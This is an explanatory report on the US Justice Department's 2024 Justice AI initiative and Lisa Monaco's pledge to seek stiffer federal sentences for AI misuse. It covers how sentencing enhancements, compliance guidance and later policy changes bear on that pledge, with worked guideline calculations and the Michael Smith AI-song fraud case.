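# The US Justice Department's "Justice AI" initiative and Lisa Monaco's call for longer sentences for AI misuse

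## What did Lisa Monaco announce in February and March 2024?

Justice AI was a series of consultations that the US Justice Department held with outside AI experts in 2024. Lisa Monaco, then the Deputy Attorney General, launched it in a speech at the University of Oxford on 14 February 2024. Lawyers and reporters mostly focused on another part of the speech, her pledge that federal prosecutors would seek longer sentences for crimes that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous. Three weeks later, in San Francisco, Monaco extended the pledge to companies.

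The Deputy Attorney General is the department's second-ranking official and runs it day to day. According to the Department of Justice's *Office of the Deputy Attorney General*, 25 of the department's components report directly to the deputy. So do the 93 U.S. Attorneys, who head the regional offices that bring most federal criminal cases. Monaco therefore supervised the prosecutors whose plans she announced. Much of the confusion about the pledge arises because she did not supervise judges.

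### Who decides a federal sentence

After a conviction in federal court, the prosecutor recommends a sentence, the defense argues for a different one, and the judge decides. All of them work from the federal sentencing guidelines, written by the Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch. The guidelines use the facts of a crime to set a numerical offense level, then combine it with the defendant's criminal history to give a recommended range of months in prison. An enhancement is a rule that raises the offense level when a stated fact is present, such as the use of a gun.

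The range bound judges until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the constitutional right to a jury trial and struck out the provision that made them mandatory. That left the guidelines "effectively advisory", according to the Court's summary, reprinted in Drug Policy Facts' *Supreme Court Opinion in Case of US v Booker*. A judge must still consider the range but may tailor the sentence to other concerns listed in statute. The Department of Justice likewise tells its lawyers in *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, a chapter of its internal manual, that trial courts "always retain discretion to vary" from the guidelines.

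An announcement like Monaco's can immediately change the sentences prosecutors ask for. Changing the recommended range requires an amendment to the sentencing guidelines, and judges still decide the sentence in each case.

### The executive order behind the speech

Monaco presented her plans partly as a response to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. Before then the administration had relied on less binding measures, which Lawfare lists as a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The order required large developers to share safety test results with the government and assigned tasks to most federal agencies. In the opening lines of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden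 described AI as holding potential for "both promise and peril" and named fraud and disinformation among the harms. The Justice Department also used the words "promise" and "peril" in the title of Monaco's Oxford speech.

Section 7.1 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gives the department its criminal-justice tasks, most of which concern the government's own conduct. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil rights law against discrimination by AI, to have the heads of the federal civil rights offices meet within 90 days, and to consider training state and local investigators. The Attorney General also had to send the President a report on the use of AI in criminal justice within 365 days. The report was to cover sentencing, parole, bail, risk assessments, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis, and to recommend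 safeguards and limits for police use.

"Sentencing" in that list refers to the use of AI in deciding sentences. Section 7.1 does not mention longer sentences for criminals who use AI, so the sentencing pledge looks like the department's own idea. Justice AI was clearly connected to the order, because Monaco meant its discussions to inform the report. The order was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

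### The Oxford speech

Monaco spoke at an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative event. She also gave the BBC an interview about elections and joined a panel discussion after the speech, according to the Oxford Martin School's *US Deputy Attorney General launches AI criminal justice initiative* (2024).

*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks* begins with the department's existing uses of AI. Its staff used AI to classify opioids and other drugs and trace their source, and to sort the more than one million tips that the public sends the FBI every year. They also used it to pull together evidence in very large cases, including those over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Monaco saw these uses as only a beginning.

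Her list of dangers was longer. She said AI could amplify existing bias, speed up the production of child sexual abuse material and help authoritarian states spread disinformation. It also made hacking easier for amateurs and made the most sophisticated cybercriminals more dangerous. She spent the most time on elections, because more than four billion people would have the chance to vote that year. Foreign adversaries could radicalize social media users with AI-generated content, impersonate sources that voters trust, or keep people from voting by spreading falsehoods about an election through chatbots and cloned voices. She said such misuse had already happened in Chicago, New Hampshire and Slovakia, but she did not describe those incidents or name any federal defendant whose crime AI had made worse.

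Monaco then argued that existing law was mostly ready for AI. She borrowed the argument from Frank Easterbrook, a judge and University of Chicago professor, who in 1996 had opposed creating a separate body of law for the internet. Easterbrook pointed out that courts had decided many cases about people selling horses, racing them and getting kicked by them. He thought collecting those cases into a "Law of the Horse" would be a mistake, because the ordinary rules on sales or injuries already cover them. Monaco likewise argued that price fixing with AI is still price fixing, and identity theft with AI is still identity theft.

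Monaco then compared AI to guns. American law has long punished crimes more heavily when the offender uses a firearm, because a firearm makes the crime more dangerous, and Monaco said AI can also make crimes more dangerous. She pledged that prosecutors would from then on seek heavier punishment wherever they "can" for offenses "made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI". If the department found that current sentencing enhancements did not adequately address the harm from AI misuse, it would seek to reform them.

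By "can," Monaco meant that prosecutors would use the discretion they already had, not that they had gained a new power. Crowell's *DOJ Announces Stiffer Penalties for Crimes Committed with the Use of AI* (2024), published the next day, noted that there was no AI-specific sentencing enhancement. Prosecutors would have to apply rules written for other purposes to AI, or ask the judge to go above the recommended range.

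Monaco's argument that AI needs no law of its own is in some tension with her argument that crimes committed with it should carry heavier penalties, as crimes committed with firearms do. She did not address this tension, but the two arguments can both hold. Easterbrook's point concerns what counts as a crime, and the firearm comparison concerns how heavily to punish it. Identity theft is the same offense with or without AI, but a thief with AI may reach far more victims. Monaco's promise of reform fits less well with the first argument, since it opened the way to a sentencing rule written specifically for AI.

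Several of the other announcements were not about sentencing. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which Monaco had launched a year earlier, would put AI at the top of its priority list. Sidley's *U.S. Department of Justice Signals Tougher Enforcement Against Artificial Intelligence Crimes* describes the strike force as a joint venture with the Commerce Department that investigates breaches of export law. Its main concern is rival states acquiring American technology, rather than criminals misusing chatbots.

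Monaco announced an Emerging Technology Board that would bring together law enforcement and civil rights staff to advise her and the Attorney General on the department's responsible use of AI. The department had also appointed its first Chief AI Officer to take charge of its use and governance of the technology, and Attorney General Merrick Garland publicly identified him as Jonathan Mayer on 22 February. As a hypothetical example of what the new internal rules would require, Monaco said the department would have to test an AI system rigorously for fairness, accuracy and safety before using it to help identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision.

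Monaco announced Justice AI last. Over six months, the department would convene people from civil society, academia, science and industry, along with foreign counterparts facing the same questions. Their discussions would help the department prepare for AI's effect on its work and inform the report Biden had ordered, which Monaco expected at the end of the year. She did not connect Justice AI to the sentencing pledge, and nothing in the text suggests that the experts were to advise on how much longer sentences should be.

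Monaco repeated the pledge in Munich later the same week. The Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Participation* (2024) repeats her Oxford wording almost exactly but adds that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences "whenever appropriate". Lawyers at Sidley also reported that she referred to offenses that use AI in a "malicious way", a phrase not in the Oxford text.

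### The San Francisco speech

On 7 March 2024 Monaco addressed the American Bar Association's annual conference on white-collar crime. The day before, the department had announced charges against a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, as the Associated Press noted in *Justice Department beefs up focus on artificial intelligence enforcement*, carried by WABE. Most of the speech was about corporate enforcement in general, and its main news was a plan to pay whistleblowers. AI took up a few paragraphs near the end.

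In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Keynote Remarks*, Monaco repeated the sword and gun comparisons and restated the pledge. Prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for both individual and corporate defendants where "AI is deliberately misused to make a white-collar crime significantly more serious." A company cannot go to prison, so a stiffer sentence for one has to mean something like a larger fine or harsher conditions of probation.

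She also gave companies a reason to manage AI risks before anyone had committed a crime. When prosecutors settle a corporate case, they assess the company's compliance program, its internal system for preventing and catching wrongdoing. They would now also consider how well it managed risks from AI, and Monaco had directed the department's Criminal Division to add this to its guidance. The first Justice AI meeting took place in the Bay Area the same day. Monaco linked Justice AI to enforcement, which she had not done in Oxford, by saying the meetings would inform the department's AI policy, including on corporate compliance.

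The wording of the pledge changed between the two speeches, and summaries often blend the two versions. In Oxford, the pledge covered any federal offense, and the test was whether the misuse of AI had made it significantly more *dangerous*. The March version concerned white-collar crime, added the word "deliberately", and changed the test to whether the crime had become significantly more *serious*. "Dangerous" suggests a risk of harm, such as the risk from a gun even when nobody fires it, while "serious" can also cover the amount of money lost, which suits fraud better.

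The word "deliberately" in the March wording could matter a good deal to a company. Monaco did not say whether managers who notice their firm's pricing software coordinating prices with rivals, and let it run, are deliberately misusing AI or only failing to stop it. She may have been choosing words for a different audience, but the March wording is narrower on this point, and there is no good reason to read it back into the Oxford pledge. In San Francisco, Monaco also left out the promise to seek reform of the enhancements and spoke of addressing AI through "our existing sentencing guidelines".

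### Undefined terms and no published memo

Monaco did not define AI in either speech. A cloned voice in a ransom call would surely count, but it is less clear whether a spelling checker or a translation tool would. She did not define misuse either, so it is unclear whether the term covers every use of AI in a crime or only uses contrary to the tool's intended purpose. She also did not say how much longer a sentence should be, whether in months, in offense levels or as a share of the usual term.

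Defense lawyers took note of the announcements at once. The law firm BakerHostetler wrote on JD Supra that the Oxford speech "raised more questions than answers" and doubted that anyone could yet tell whether courts would accept the approach. Debevoise's lawyers, in *DOJ Announces Initiative to Combat AI-Assisted Crime* (2024), were waiting to see whether further guidance would explain when prosecutors would seek longer sentences. After the March speech, Mintz reminded clients in *DOJ Deputy Chief Announces "Stiffer Sentences" for AI-Related White-Collar Crime* that the courts had not endorsed the approach.

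The department never published the guidance that Debevoise was waiting for, and no public memorandum tells federal prosecutors when or how to seek a longer sentence because of AI. Legal Dive reported in February that prosecutors "are being instructed" to seek stiffer sentences, but supported this only with quotations from the speech. Digital Watch's *US Deputy AG* reported that Monaco had instructed prosecutors to "impose" harsher penalties, which only a judge can do.

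The Justice Department later also described this as an instruction. *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, a summary of its work from 2021 to 2025, lists "instructing federal prosecutors" to seek longer prison terms among the department's achievements. The document links to speeches, press releases and compliance guidance, but not to a memo on sentencing. An internal instruction may exist, but nobody outside the department can check what it requires or whether prosecutors followed it.

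The Department of Justice's *General Department Policies Regarding Charging, Pleas, and Sentencing* (2022), issued by Garland, set the rules that applied when Monaco spoke. Prosecutors should generally recommend a sentence within the guideline range. Anyone who wanted to go above it had to give specific reasons, record them in the case file and get a supervisor's approval. Garland put the Deputy Attorney General in charge of carrying out the policy and issuing further guidance, so Monaco could have added a paragraph on AI. Without one, a prosecutor who wanted a sentence above the range because of AI had to justify it case by case, as before the Oxford speech.

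The Justice Department did put the compliance part of the San Francisco speech into writing. By September 2024, it had given prosecutors criteria for judging how a company manages its AI risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024).

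## What came of Justice AI and the department's other follow-up?

Before the Biden administration ended in January 2025, the department finished the compliance guidance, appointed a Chief AI Officer, set up a board to govern its own use of AI, held six Justice AI meetings and sent Biden the report he had ordered. Most of this work concerned how the government and companies should use AI, and very little concerned punishing people who commit crimes with it.

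### Jonathan Mayer and the Emerging Technology Board

Jonathan Mayer was an assistant professor at Princeton with a doctorate in computer science and a law degree. He started at the department at the end of January 2024, about two weeks before the Oxford speech, and committed to stay at least 12 months, according to Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* (2024).

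Garland appointed Mayer to two posts. As Chief Science and Technology Advisor, Mayer advised the department's leaders on cybersecurity, AI and other technical subjects, and on recruiting technical experts. As Chief AI Officer, a post that Biden's executive order required, he worked on AI policy within the department and with other agencies, and led the Emerging Technology Board. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer* places him in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops the department's major policy initiatives and was building a team of technologists. His listed duties did not include sentencing policy.

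Monaco had first announced the board in November 2023, before she mentioned it in the Oxford speech. Its members came from 20 parts of the department, including the FBI, the Bureau of Prisons and the Civil Rights Division. Mayer chaired it unless Monaco attended.

The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) describes how the board would work. The memorandum, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set detailed rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The board would review reports from each part of the department on its uses of AI. The Chief AI Officer would then decide which uses could affect people's rights or safety, and those would need an impact assessment and real-world testing. If a use fell short of the minimum requirements and had no waiver, the Chief AI Officer would stop its launch or order the department to shut it down.

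The department hoped to assess and test every such use by the end of 2025, but it acknowledged some obstacles. Most of its AI systems were commercial products, so it generally had no access to their code, models or data. Limits on money and hiring also made it hard to recruit specialists. In November 2024 the department's inspector general criticized it for having no up-to-date public AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy*.

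### The six Justice AI meetings

Monaco held the six meetings between March and the summer of 2024, roughly the period she had planned. After the first meeting, in the Bay Area, she took the series abroad. According to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Trip to Brussels*, she met Eva Maydell and other leaders of the European Parliament, which had recently passed the EU's AI Act, in Brussels in June. They discussed how AI was changing the way people commit crimes and how hostile states might use it to undermine that year's elections.

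Monaco and the Criminal Division also met corporate compliance executives to hear how companies were using AI and handling its risks. For the sixth meeting, she invited privacy and consumer groups to the department. The department's *Update on Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Justice AI Convenings* lists algorithmic discrimination, the use of AI to target vulnerable people, bulk data collection and biometric privacy among the topics. For the series as a whole, the department's October compliance plan adds civil rights, cybersecurity, child sexual abuse material and sexual images shared without consent, but neither list includes sentencing.

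The meetings' effect is hard to judge. In its update on the sixth meeting, the department did not name the groups that came or report what they recommended. The best evidence of influence comes from the discussion with compliance executives. The department said in advance that this discussion would inform its revised guidance for prosecutors, and the revision followed within weeks.

The department held one related public event, the Criminal Division's AI symposium that autumn. It drew people from government, industry, universities and civil society, according to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Criminal Division's Symposium on Artificial Intelligence in the Justice Department*. At the symposium, a senior official announced further meetings with AI researchers and companies on how the department could support independent research into AI accountability.

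### The December 2024 report

The department sent Biden a shorter version of its report on 29 October 2024, within the 365-day deadline, and the 77-page final version on 3 December. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), draws on the Justice AI meetings, written public comments, and four sessions that the Civil Rights Division held with federal, state and local agencies.

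The department defined AI broadly enough that no system was too simple to count. It wrote that most AI in criminal justice was still conventional statistics, though agencies had begun to use generative AI. It sorted the uses into four groups and gave each a chapter.

The first covers identification and surveillance, including facial recognition, fingerprint matching and license plate readers. The department cited public reports of seven mistaken arrests linked to facial recognition, almost all of Black people. The chapter on forensic analysis covers uses such as comparing DNA, tracing seized drugs and deciding which electronic evidence to examine first. The main difficulty with these uses is as much legal as technical, because a court needs evidence whose reliability an expert can explain and check.

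Predictive policing means forecasting where crime will cluster, or who is likely to commit it or be a victim of it. The forecasts rest on historical records, which have gaps and can reflect human bias, so police who follow them may over-police the same neighborhoods again. Some agencies had moved away from forecasts about individuals because they found them of little use and a threat to privacy. The last group, risk assessment, covers tools that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, which officials use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The department thought such tools could be more accurate than human judgment alone, but warned that they can fail when nobody has validated them on local data.

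Most of the general recommendations describe what an agency should do before it starts using an AI system. It should ask whether AI is the best solution, find out what data the system was trained on, and test it under realistic conditions, if possible through an independent third party. It should also compare the system with the process it would replace. If the agency cannot reduce the risks to people's rights or safety enough, it must be free to decide against using the system. Once a system is running, the agency should audit it regularly and keep consulting the people it affects. AI output should never be the only basis for decisions as serious as an arrest or the length of a sentence.

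The report's recommendations are not binding. The department stated in a disclaimer that the report was not government policy, and it accepted that small agencies might be unable to follow every recommendation.

The report also doesn't follow up on the sentencing pledge. It covers the justice system's own use of AI, and it discusses sentencing in the chapter on risk assessment, as a decision that software can inform. None of the closing recommendations concerns people who commit crimes with AI. The introduction lists the department's own AI work since November 2023, including the compliance guidance but not the pledge. The report's focus fits what Biden had asked for. The department pursued the pledge separately, in a July 2024 letter to the Sentencing Commission.

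### The September 2024 compliance guidance

Since 2017, the Criminal Division has published the questions it uses to judge a company's compliance program. It added AI to those questions on 23 September 2024, according to *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024).

Most of the AI questions in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) come under risk assessment. Prosecutors should ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it handles AI risks within its wider risk management. They should also ask who is accountable for the AI, how the company trains its employees to use it, and what "baseline of human decision-making" it uses to assess the system. The questions also cover AI used in the compliance program, such as software that flags suspicious payments.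 Under a later heading on testing, prosecutors ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values.

Prosecutors are to ask how the company reduces the risk of "deliberate or reckless misuse", including by insiders, which goes beyond the deliberate misuse in Monaco's March speech. Managers who let their pricing software coordinate prices with rivals would struggle to answer well, whether or not their conduct was deliberate.

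The guidance also defines AI, which the speeches did not. The Criminal Division took the definition from OMB's memorandum M-24-10. It covers systems that learn from data, systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, and several other types. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore cover a translation tool built on machine learning but not a spelling checker that looks words up in a fixed list. The department did not extend the definition to the sentencing pledge.

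A company's answers can affect whether prosecutors charge it, what form a settlement takes, how large any financial penalty is and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. Separately, under the sentencing guidelines, courts consider an effective program when calculating a company's fine. There is no fixed formula, and a crime does not by itself show that the program failed. The Department of Justice also requires prosecutors to look at AI risks in antitrust investigations.

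The department did put in writing how AI affects punishment for companies. A company can earn more lenient treatment by controlling its AI well, and risks losing that credit if its controls are poor. This differs from imposing a stiffer sentence for using AI in a crime.

### What survived the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he returned to office. OMB under Trump nonetheless kept the Chief AI Officers and the inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

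In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, a memorandum that still governs how agencies use AI. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. Larger agencies also had to convene an AI governance board within 90 days and publish a strategy within 180. Special safeguards now apply to "high-impact" AI, a single category that replaced the separate ones for rights and safety.

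The Justice Department did some of this and was late with the rest. It kept up its AI inventory, which had 315 entries in 2025, 188 of them for AI in active use, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. About 62% of the deployed uses were in law enforcement. Agencies' strategies were due on 30 September 2025 and their detailed policies on 29 December 2025, according to the National Law Review. In April 2026 the department had still not completed an interim AI policy, a strategy or a compliance plan, according to its *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026). Seventeen months earlier, the inspector general had complained that it lacked a current strategy.

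Mayer left in early 2025 and returned to Princeton. He had promised only a year, so his departure may have had nothing to do with the new administration's policies. The Department of Justice describes working with the Chief AI Officer on the new memorandum during 2025, so someone held the post after him, but the department does not name the person. It later advertised the job with both of Mayer's titles and a closing date of 10 June 2026. Mayer had reported to the Deputy Attorney General, but the new hire would normally report to the head of the Office of Legal Policy. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, lists "Unknown" for the Justice Department.

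Justice AI ended once Monaco had held her meetings, so it did not need to be repealed. The department had planned to follow it with regular meetings where outsiders could comment on its own use of AI, but there is no sign that these took place, and the plan seems to have lapsed. It is unclear whether the Emerging Technology Board still exists under that name, although the new rules require a board of its kind.

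The revocation had little effect on the December 2024 report, which the department had already delivered and which was never binding. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, still called the report "a valuable resource" after the policy changed.

Trump's revocation did not cancel the compliance guidance either, because the guidance is based on the department's own manual and the sentencing guidelines. But the Criminal Division can rewrite it at any time, and as of late 2026 it is unclear whether prosecutors still ask companies the AI questions. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force did not depend on Biden's order either, since Monaco launched it months before he signed the order. Her instruction to put AI first was based on her own authority, so a successor could drop that priority without announcing it. The strike force's present status is also unclear.

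The department has meanwhile taken on a different kind of AI work. In a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the Attorney General set up a group of that name. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, its main job is to challenge state laws that regulate AI. Trump had ordered its creation a month earlier, arguing that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation.

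## How can AI misuse lengthen a federal sentence under existing rules?

Under the rules in force when Monaco spoke, a prosecutor could seek extra prison time for AI misuse by arguing that the crime was unusually complex, that the offender used a special skill, or that the case deserved a sentence above the recommended range. Each argument depends on the facts of the crime, and none clearly covers AI misuse.

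### How a court reaches a sentence

The calculation starts from a base offense level, which depends on the type of crime. Wire fraud, the usual charge for a fraud committed online or by phone, starts at 7. The court adds levels for aggravating facts specific to that type of crime, such as the amount of money lost. It then makes any Chapter Three adjustments, which can apply to any type of crime and include a reduction for defendants who accept responsibility, usually by pleading guilty. To prove a disputed fact, the prosecutor generally has to show only that it is more likely true than not.

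The judge looks up the resulting offense level in a table with 43 levels down the side and six criminal history categories across the top. A first offender falls in Category I. At level 21, the range for that category is 37 to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026).

The judge then weighs the factors in 18 U.S.C. 3553(a), including the circumstances and seriousness of the crime, deterrence, the protection of the public and the recommended range itself. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the purposes the statute lists, and it cannot exceed the maximum Congress set for the crime.

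### Sophisticated means

The sophisticated-means enhancement for fraud, §2B1.1(b)(10)(C), adds two offense levels and raises any result still below level 12 to 12. The prosecutor must show "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct in carrying out or hiding the crime, a definition reprinted in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025). The official examples, which predate modern AI, include shell companies, offshore accounts, and a telemarketing scheme with its main office in one jurisdiction and its callers in another.

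The effect depends on the size of the fraud. Suppose two first offenders commit wire fraud, one taking $1 million and the other $12,000, and no other increases or reductions apply.

| | $1 million fraud | $12,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Base offense level | 7 | 7 |
| Increase for the loss | 14 | 2 |
| Offense level | 21 | 9 |
| Recommended range | 37–46 months | 4–10 months |
| Offense level with sophisticated means | 23 | 12 |
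| Recommended range with sophisticated means | 46–57 months | 10–16 months |

In the larger case, the enhancement adds nine months to the bottom of the range and 11 to the top. Both ranges include 46 months, so a judge could choose that sentence with or without the enhancement. In the smaller case, the floor turns a two-level increase into a three-level one, and the minimum rises from four months to 10. At level 9, the guidelines allow probation if the offender spends at least four months in home detention or similar confinement. At level 12, they no longer provide for probation, and the offender must serve at least half of the 10-month minimum in prison.

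In a fraud case, the enhancement applies only if the defendant intentionally engaged in the complex conduct or caused it, however impressive the AI was. Someone who only moved the money for a gang could argue that the deepfakes were other people's work. Only a few guidelines include the enhancement. Three tax guidelines have a version of it, and the money-laundering guideline has a similar one for "sophisticated laundering", but a prosecutor cannot use it for threats or child sexual abuse material. Some guidelines for sexual and drug offenses raise the offense level for using a computer, but that increase would be the same with or without AI.

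The enhancement for sophisticated means may add nothing to a foreign gang's sentence. A neighboring clause adds the same two levels when a substantial part of a fraud took place outside the United States, and a court can't apply both increases.

### Special skills

The special-skill adjustment, §3B1.3, also adds two levels, and it is not limited to fraud because it is in Chapter Three. The prosecutor must show that the defendant had a skill that the general public lacks, "usually requiring substantial education, training, or licensing", and that it "significantly facilitated" committing or hiding the crime. In an opinion reprinted by FindLaw, a court held that a defendant's specialized training and many years as an Internal Revenue Service employee were enough to support the adjustment.

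Computing expertise can qualify as a special skill. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2010) agreed that the defendant Kyereme, who had a degree in information systems and two others, possessed such a skill. Whether a defendant used the skill in the crime is a separate question, because a computer scientist who commits fraud with an ordinary chatbot may not have needed that expertise.

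The definition is harder to apply to people who teach themselves. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2017) noted that the official examples include pilots, lawyers, doctors and accountants, in a case where a tax preparer argued that she had too little formal training to qualify. The word "usually" in the definition leaves some room for skill acquired in other ways. A self-taught programmer who modifies an AI model to remove its safeguards could plausibly qualify.

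### Is using a chatbot enough?

Typing a request into a chatbot should satisfy neither test. It takes no substantial training, and asking for a convincing email is not complex conduct, even if the software that writes it is complex. A prosecutor could answer that the definition of sophisticated means refers to the conduct of the offense, so the court should consider the whole scheme. That argument is good if the offender used AI to run hundreds of false identities across many accounts, but weak if the offender asked for one email and sent it.

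Judges may apply the enhancement more broadly than its wording suggests. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has received complaints that courts impose it for the use of common technologies. If those complaints are accurate, some defendants could receive two extra offense levels for using a chatbot.

The two tests also fit poorly with Monaco's worry that AI would make hacking easier for amateurs. An amateur who relies on AI has no special skill, and the offender's conduct becomes harder to call complex as the tool makes the crime easier. The rules therefore work better against experts who build or adapt AI systems than against amateurs whom AI has made dangerous.

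### A worked example from a former prosecutor

A month after the Oxford speech, VonCannon (2024), a former federal prosecutor, calculated what the pledge could mean in a large case. *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice* uses a real fraud in Hong Kong as its example. Scammers used deepfakes to impersonate a multinational firm's chief financial officer and other staff on a video call, and employees sent them more than $25 million. VonCannon supposed that an American prosecutor had convicted the ringleader, a first offender, of wire fraud.

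She calculated a range of 78 to 97 months without any increase for AI. The sophisticated-means enhancement raised it to 97 to 121 months. If the ringleader had also used computer science training to make the deepfakes, the special-skill adjustment could raise it to 121 to 151 months, about four years above the original range.

Her figures need some correction. She began at level 6, but the base level for wire fraud is 7 because the crime carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The loss table effective 1 November 2026 adds 20 levels for a loss of this size, down from 22. The range is now 70 to 87 months before the two increases and 108 to 135 months with both. If the ringleader had run the scheme from abroad, the first two-level increase would apply even without AI.

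Most of the offense level in this example comes from the amount stolen. When AI lets a criminal steal more, the loss table already raises the offense level, often by more than the sophisticated-means enhancement would. Under the new table, using AI to steal $3 million instead of $300,000 adds six levels. The case for an extra increase is stronger where the harm is hard to measure in dollars, as with a fraud that nearly succeeded or false information about an election.

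### Asking for more than the range

If no enhancement covers a defendant's use of AI, a prosecutor can still ask for a sentence above the guideline range. Until November 2025, the prosecutor could seek either a departure, based on grounds listed in the guidelines, or a variance, based on the factors in section 3553(a). The Sentencing Commission has since removed almost all departures. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* lists the ones that remain, which shorten sentences for defendants who help investigators or plead guilty early under special programs.

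The change may make little practical difference. Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines* explains that the judge still calculates the range as a starting point and then considers all the factors in the statute. The firm did not expect white-collar sentencing practice to change much.

This route suits the pledge best because prosecutors can argue directly about danger, without having to show complexity or training. VonCannon expected them to cite the added risk to victims, the need to deter others from using AI in the same way, and the need to protect the public from the defendant. But the request adds no fixed number of levels or months, and a judge can reject it if they think the range already reflects the harm.

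### How far the firearm comparison goes

Monaco's comparison of AI to a firearm is only a loose description of the law. Under 18 U.S.C. 924(c), a person who uses or carries a gun during a violent crime or drug trafficking crime faces at least five years in prison on top of the sentence for the crime itself. The minimum rises to seven years for brandishing the gun and ten for firing it. Congress wrote these penalties, prosecutors must charge the gun offense separately and prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, and judges have very little power to impose less than the minimum.

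Neither federal statute nor the sentencing guidelines provided a specific sentence increase for using AI. A prosecutor had to persuade a judge that AI made the crime complex, skilled or unusually serious, and the judge could still impose a lower sentence.

Congress has since passed a law aimed partly at deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. The act does not add prison time for using AI the way federal law does for using a gun in some crimes. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the maximum sentence for publishing an image is two years if it shows an adult and three years if it shows a minor, whether the image is real or a digital forgery.

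The comparison with guns is more persuasive as an argument about what the law should be, but guns are much easier to define than AI. A court can usually decide whether an object is a firearm and whether the offender fired it. AI ranges from autocomplete to systems that can carry out a long hacking campaign, and much of it adds no danger to a crime. Monaco's phrase "significantly more dangerous" in principle excludes trivial uses, but she did not explain how to measure the added danger.

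### The objection that the pledge was vague

Defense lawyers complained in 2024 that the pledge lacked definitions and guidance. VonCannon said it was also unclear how "tenuous" the connection to AI would have to be for prosecutors not to seek a longer sentence. She advised defense lawyers to find out early whether the client or any accomplice had used AI, and warned that AI use could also lead to larger fines and limits on using AI after release from prison.

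Monaco described what prosecutors would request, and a vague request does not by itself lengthen a sentence. A judge still has to find that the conduct meets the definition in the sentencing guidelines, or explain why the facts justify a sentence above the guideline range, and the defense can contest both. Sentencing law also relies on broad terms such as "seriousness" because crimes vary, and a strict definition of AI written in early 2024 might have become outdated.

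This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Most federal defendants plead guilty, so they must decide on a plea offer before any judge has ruled on an enhancement. If nobody knows when prosecutors will treat AI as an aggravating factor, defense lawyers cannot advise on the offer with much confidence, and two offices may treat similar defendants differently. A page of examples from the department would have helped without binding prosecutors to a rigid rule.

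### The Michael Smith prosecution

One example is the court case of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to streaming services and used up to 10,000 bot accounts to play them, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). He collected about $8.1 million in royalties that would otherwise have gone to other artists and songwriters.

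According to Fortune (2024), prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Smith used AI to create tens of thousands of songs so that the fake streams would not alert the platforms. The scheme produced about 661,000 streams a day, which would stand out on a single song but comes to about 33 plays each across 20,000 songs. Smith could hardly have written that many songs himself. Using AI this way is a much better candidate for sophisticated means than a request to a chatbot, although the network of bots might have qualified without the AI.

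Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The charge carried a maximum sentence of five years, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*. No argument about AI could lengthen his sentence beyond that maximum.

On 6 October 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had sought at least 46 months, and the defense had sought no prison time. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super Intelligence-Assisted* (2026), U.S. Attorney Jamie McDonald said Smith had "exploited super intelligence technology". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

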